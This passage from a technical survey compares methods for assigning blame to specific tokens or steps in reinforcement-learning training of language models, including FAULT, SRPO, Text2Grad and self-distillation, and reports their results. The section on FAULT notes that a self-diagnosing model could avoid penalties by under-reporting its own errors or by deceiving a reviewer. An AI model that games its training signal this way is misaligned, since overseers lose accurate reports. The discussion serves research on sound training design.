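$$r_j = \text{toxicity}(s_1 \dots s_{j-1}) - \text{toxicity}(s_1 \dots s_j)$$

This method is prefix blame with the sign reversed and a classifier in place of rollouts. The intermediate scores cancel when the sentence rewards are added, so the total differs from a whole-answer reward only by a constant, and the method mainly changes where in the text the reward is given.

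The researchers trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. For each prompt, they scored the most toxic of four outputs. The average score was 0.192 before training, 0.130 after training with a whole-answer reward and 0.081 after training with sentence rewards. The sentence rewards also harmed fluency less. However, the outputs were at most 48 tokens long, or about two sentences of the debugging answer, and the same classifier supplied both the rewards and the final scores. In a longer answer, a second insult might barely raise a score that the first had already raised, so training would barely penalize it.

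In a second experiment, on factual questions, people marked irrelevant passages and false statements, and noted missing information. This took about six minutes per question, about as long as ranking four answers. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model for each kind of fault. People preferred the resulting answers to those from ordinary preference training in 30.5% of cases and considered them worse in 24.5%.

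The three rewards also limited each other's side effects. Without the penalty for irrelevant text, answers became about 75% longer because the model copied large amounts of its source material. A reward that targets only insults could also have a side effect, such as empty politeness.

### From a written critique to token rewards

A critic usually explains a fault in words, while training needs numbers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Text2Grad*, convert one into the other. GPT-4o first reasons about an answer, then writes a critique and quotes the good and bad passages that the critique supports. A smaller model learns to do the same. Each token in a good passage gets a reward δ of +1, each token in a bad passage gets −1, and the rest get 0. Leaving aside some refinements, the parameters then move in the direction

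$$g = \sum_t \delta_t \, \nabla \log P(y_t \mid x, y_1 \dots y_{t-1})$$

The gradient ∇ log P is the change in parameters that raises the probability of token t fastest, so a δ of −1 lowers that probability. In the debugging answer, sentences 8 and 15 would get −1 and the working fix +1. Tokens with a reward of 0 can still receive some credit because the full method also passes later rewards back to earlier tokens.

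The table compares versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The code score is the average percentage of programming problems solved across four tests, and ROUGE-L measures overlap with human-written summaries.

| Training | Code, % solved | Summaries, ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 61.1 | 0.195 |
| One score for the whole answer | 62.5 | 0.262 |
| Marked passages, without reasoning first | 59.2 | 0.275 |
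| Labels on about 70% of tokens | not tested | 0.196 |
| Text2Grad | 66.1 | 0.291 |

Without the reasoning step, the code model did worse than before the training. On summaries, labelling most tokens produced almost no improvement, probably because many of the labels fell on words such as "the" that had nothing to do with quality. Assigning blame to specific parts of an answer can therefore work less well than giving the whole answer a single score.

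Self-distillation gets token-level credit from a critique without marking any passages. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced a widely used version. The model scores its own answer twice, once with only the request in its context and once with feedback f as well. The feedback can be the correct answer, a failed test or a compiler error, as *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (2026) explains. The credit for a token is the change in its log-probability:

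$$c_t = \log \frac{P(y_t \mid x, f, y_1 \dots y_{t-1})}{P(y_t \mid x, y_1 \dots y_{t-1})}$$

Suppose the feedback "sentence 8 insults the user" lowers the probability of "idiot" from 0.60 to 0.01. The credit for "idiot" is then −4.1, while the credit for tokens in the working fix stays near zero. Training moves the version of the model without feedback towards the version with it. *DemoPSD* (2026) notes that the version with feedback has to stay fixed during each update, because otherwise it could move towards the other version and learn to ignore the feedback.

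This credit is local, so it ignores a token's later effects. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves that ignoring them can lead to a worse model even in a two-step problem. In the earlier example, "This is a beginner's mistake" gets no blame if the model with feedback accepts it, even though it made an insult much more likely.

Quoting the insult in the feedback might also make the model more likely to repeat it, as quoting a failed call did in Gumaan's experiments. "Idiot" would then get positive credit, and training would encourage the insult. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) describes a method that doesn't score the failed tokens. The model writes a second answer with the feedback in its context, and training makes it more likely to give good second answers on its first try.

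### Replacing the first wrong step

Lowering the probability of a bad step doesn't tell the model what to write instead. Intervention Training, the method of Yang and colleagues, supplies a replacement. It uses mathematics problems that come with a reference solution:

1. The model attempts a problem and fails.
2. It compares its attempt with the reference solution, checks each step and names the first wrong one.
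3. It writes a single step to replace the wrong one. The researchers discard replacements that reveal the final answer.
4. The model continues from the replacement 32 times. The researchers keep the replacement if at least one continuation succeeds.
5. They fine-tune the model on the steps before the error, followed by the replacement. They leave out everything after it.
6. They continue with ordinary GRPO.

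A 4-billion-parameter model was able to do all of this itself because comparing an attempt with a reference is easier than solving the problem. To test the replacements, the researchers chose 334 problems that the model had failed to solve in 128 attempts.

| The model continues from | Problems solved at least once | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 40 | 0.10% |
| The steps before the error | 31 | 0.07% |
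| The steps before the error, and the error | 29 | 0.07% |
| The steps before the error, and a replacement written without the reference | 47 | 0.17% |
| The steps before the error, and a replacement written with the reference | 80 | 1.56% |

Deleting the error and trying again worked no better than leaving it in. On problems this hard, the model probably makes another mistake at the same point, so the bad step has to be replaced with a better one. Most of these success rates are too low for the stated 32 attempts per problem and fit 128 better, so the number of attempts may have differed between rows.

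The researchers also tried hints, which were the opening lines of the reference solution. On 176 problems, the model solved 11 with hints, 18 with replacements and 25 with both. This comparison is biased against hints, because the researchers chose problems on which 16 attempts with hints had already failed.

The results of fine-tuning depended on which parts of the text the model learned from. In a test on 235 problems, the trained model solved 202 at least once. It solved 162 when the training left out the steps before the error, and 111 when the training included the rest of the successful solution. Yang and colleagues suggest that copying a whole solution narrows the range of approaches the model later explores.

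For the debugging answer, the training example would be sentences 1 to 7 followed by "Start this counter at zero", with nothing after it. The probabilities of all possible continuations add up to 1, so making this sentence more likely leaves less probability for the insult. The seven good sentences also become more likely, whereas GRPO would have penalised them.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad-level problems.

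| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 11.7% |
| GRPO alone | 23.5% |
| Reference solutions, then GRPO | 11.6% |
| Complete rewrites of failed solutions, then GRPO | 15.5% |
| Intervention Training, including GRPO | 25.6% |

GRPO alone provides about 12 of the nearly 14 points gained. With only 40 test problems, the other two points are less than one more correct answer would add. The average lead over GRPO alone across four benchmarks and the training problems was more convincing, at 5.5 points.

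Training on complete rewrites worked much worse than training on solutions with single steps replaced. The replacements were usually under 200 tokens long, in solutions that averaged nearly 7,000, so the model had written most of the training text itself. Training a model on text it would rarely write tends to disrupt what it already does well.

### Resampling from the faulty step

Most chat requests don't come with a reference answer. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only a verdict on each finished answer. In Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO), the model attempts a problem until an attempt fails, then reads its own numbered steps and names the first wrong one. The software keeps the steps before the error and samples four continuations from there. It computes advantages within this group and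 updates the model only on the continuations' tokens. Four ordinary attempts from the beginning form a second group.

The continuations share a prefix, so any difference in their rewards must come from the text after it. Suppose the model continues four times from the end of sentence 7, and one continuation insults the user. That continuation gets −1.73, the other three get +0.58, and sentences 1 to 7 are neither rewarded nor penalized.

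Samanta and colleagues trained two models on 400 olympiad problems and tested them on ten sets of questions about mathematics, science and everyday reasoning. SRPO scored highest on seven sets with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and on six with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. To find out whether locating the error matters, the researchers also restarted from random steps, and they describe the results as about equal to GRPO's.

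The scores give mixed evidence that locating the error helps. On physics questions, the Qwen model scored 26.9% with GRPO, 39.8% with random restarts and 45.5% with SRPO, so restarting from a random point achieved most of the gain. The two restart methods' scores also varied by about 12 points between training runs. On new olympiad problems of the kind used for training, none of these methods raised the Qwen model's score above its original 26.0%. The clearest evidence for locating the error comes from programming, where SRPO reached the same pass rate two to three times as fast as GRPO or random restarts, although that test reused the training problems with different unit tests.

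The paper also contains a theorem about the value of a good locator. It assumes that at a fraction p of the points in the model's attempts, some next step would raise the expected reward by at least a set amount, and that the locator identifies these points without error. Compared with random restarts, using this locator multiplies the number of rollouts needed by p² and the guaranteed improvement from an update by 1/(2p). If p is 10%, the method needs a hundredth of the rollouts and guarantees five times the improvement. The theorem covers a single update, and the comparison is between guaranteed minimums.

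Locators make many mistakes. Samanta and colleagues compared the restart points that OLMo chose in programming tasks with those chosen by Claude Opus 4.5. About half of OLMo's came too late, leaving the error in the prefix. At least one of four continuations succeeded 16.3% of the time from these prefixes, compared with 28.7% from clean ones. When the error's location is uncertain, a locator should therefore choose the earlier step.

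### Putting a price on each error

If every attempt in a group fails, a method that relies on final outcomes has nothing to compare, even if one attempt contains a single mistake and another is hopeless. *My FAULT* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) addresses this for agents that act over many steps. Its method, FAULT, has the model diagnose its own finished runs. For each error, the model records a type, a step number and an exact quotation from that step, and a program rejects the entry if the quotation isn't in that step. As with CriticGPT's quotations, a match proves only that the text exists. The model first learns the format from diagnoses by GPT-5.6 Sol, 95.4% of which passed the quotation check.

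Next, FAULT assigns a weight to each type of error. A statistical model compares successful and failed runs of the same task and estimates how strongly each type is associated with failure. The type with the strongest association gets a weight of 1, and types that aren't associated with failure get 0. These are correlations, so a type can get a high weight without causing failures. For example, an agent may search the same cupboard twice because it is already lost.

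For a run of T steps with nₖ errors of type k, each with price wₖ, the total penalty P and the share δₜ for step t are

$$P = \lambda \min\left(1, \sum_k w_k \frac{n_k}{T}\right), \qquad \delta_t = P \, \frac{h_t}{\sum_r h_r}$$

Here hₜ is the sum of the weights of the errors at step t, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps, repeats a cupboard search at steps 4 and 9 (weight 0.5 each) and picks up the wrong object at step 12 (weight 1). If λ is 0.5, the total penalty is 0.5 × 2/20 = 0.05, with 0.025 assigned to step 12 and 0.0125 each to steps 4 and 9. A cap keeps the total penalty smaller than the difference in reward between success and failure, so a successful run with errors still gets a higher reward than any failed run.

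In ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks, FAULT got a usable training signal from 95% of groups of runs, compared with 41% for GRPO. This measures only whether the runs in a group received different amounts of credit. Random penalties could also score well on it, so a high percentage doesn't show that FAULT penalizes the right step, which matters more.

To test whether FAULT penalizes the decisive error most, Zhu and colleagues had a separate language model mark that error in 300 failed runs. They ranked the steps of each run by penalty and averaged 1/rank for the marked step, so a perfect method would score 1. FAULT scored 0.494 and a random ranking 0.266. The marked step had the largest penalty in only 82 runs. The marks also come from a single model, and in the earlier tests of agent failures, prompted models often chose the wrong step.

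The table gives results for a 4-billion-parameter model. Both methods started from the version that had learned to diagnose errors.

| Task | Maximum steps | GRPO | FAULT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, tasks completed | 30 | 71.6% | 91.0% |
| Online shopping, average score | 15 | 82.2 | 88.5 |
| Answering questions by searching | 4 | 45.7% | 43.8% |

FAULT did slightly worse on the shortest task. When a run has at most four steps, judging the whole run already nearly locates the faulty step, so mistakes in the diagnosis may outweigh the benefit of locating it more precisely. Learning to diagnose errors also helped by itself. Without that training first, the original model completed only 49.3% of the ALFWorld tasks after GRPO.

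The same model acts and diagnoses its errors. If reinforcement learning also updated the diagnosis tokens, the easiest way for the model to avoid penalties would be to report fewer errors. FAULT therefore applies no policy gradient to those tokens. The two roles still share parameters, so the diagnoses could get worse indirectly, but over one training run, the share of known errors that the model reported rose from 66% to 71%.

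*Deliberative Credit Assignment*, a forum proposal without experiments, recommends a separate reviewer because models tend to defend their own output. The reviewer would divide the reward among the steps but could not change the total, so a model would gain no extra reward by deceiving the reviewer. FAULT lacks the safeguard of a fixed total, since a run with fewer reported errors gets a smaller penalty.

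### Errors left in the training text

The retraction methods in the previous section mostly avoid training a model to write the fault itself. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) found in *Physics of Language Models* that this precaution may be unnecessary in mathematics. They pretrained small models on artificial school problems whose solutions included wrong beginnings of steps, each followed by a marker and then the correct step. When an error had a 50% chance of appearing before each step, accuracy on the hardest problems of one type was 94%, compared with 78% for a model trained on the same amount of text without errors.

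Training the models to predict the errors did little harm. With an error rate of 20%, the trained models made fewer than 0.3 retractions per problem, because a correct step was still the most likely continuation at each point. This is less reassuring for insults, because even a rare insult matters if the user sees it, while a wrong step that the model corrects only adds a few tokens.

Locating errors without training the model on them gave a smaller gain. Ye and colleagues took a model trained on error-free text and added a detector that classified steps with 99% accuracy. Whenever the detector found an error, the model went back one sentence and tried again. This raised the model's accuracy from 78% to only 80%.

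Light fine-tuning, which adjusts a small set of added parameters, didn't teach an error-free model to correct itself either. Full fine-tuning did, but it took about as much computation as pretraining. Training finished models to retract harmful text has worked, perhaps because a polite sentence or a refusal is easier to find than the one correct next step.

### What false blame does to a model

In a retry, missing a fault is usually worse than blaming a good sentence, because the user sees the fault. In training, blaming a good sentence may be worse. Wang and colleagues argue that a reward with the wrong sign pushes the parameters in the wrong direction, while a missed passage only leaves less to learn from. If the critic misses an insult, another answer may provide a similar example, but blaming the working fix makes the model less likely to give that fix to any user.

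False blame does more damage when the critic's mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose one of an answer's 20 sentences is at fault, and a critic blames the right sentence half of the time. If its mistakes are spread evenly over the other sentences, the faulty sentence gets 19 times as much blame as any good one, which is far better than GRPO's equal blame for every sentence. But if the mistakes always fall on the same good sentence, that sentence gets as much blame as the faulty one. A critic that wrongly flags "kill the old process", like the guard in the earlier example, could teach a model to stop giving correct technical instructions, and more training data would make this worse.

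Missed faults can follow a pattern too. If a critic recognises open insults like sentence 8 but never indirect ones like sentence 15, the trained model would learn to avoid only the open ones. Before training, developers can look for both patterns by having people check a sample of the blamed and unblamed sentences, grouped by kind of fault.

Of these experiments, only Wu and colleagues' test with GPT-2 measured harmful text. Text2Grad was tested on summaries, code and question answering, Intervention Training and the pretraining experiments on mathematics, SRPO on reasoning and code, and FAULT on agents. Software can check the result in most of these tasks, so if correct text is marked as an error, the trained model will usually get a lower score that reveals the problem. A test that counts only insults wouldn't show that the model had also stopped explaining the bug, so training on located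 harm needs a second measure, such as how often the answer still contains a working fix.
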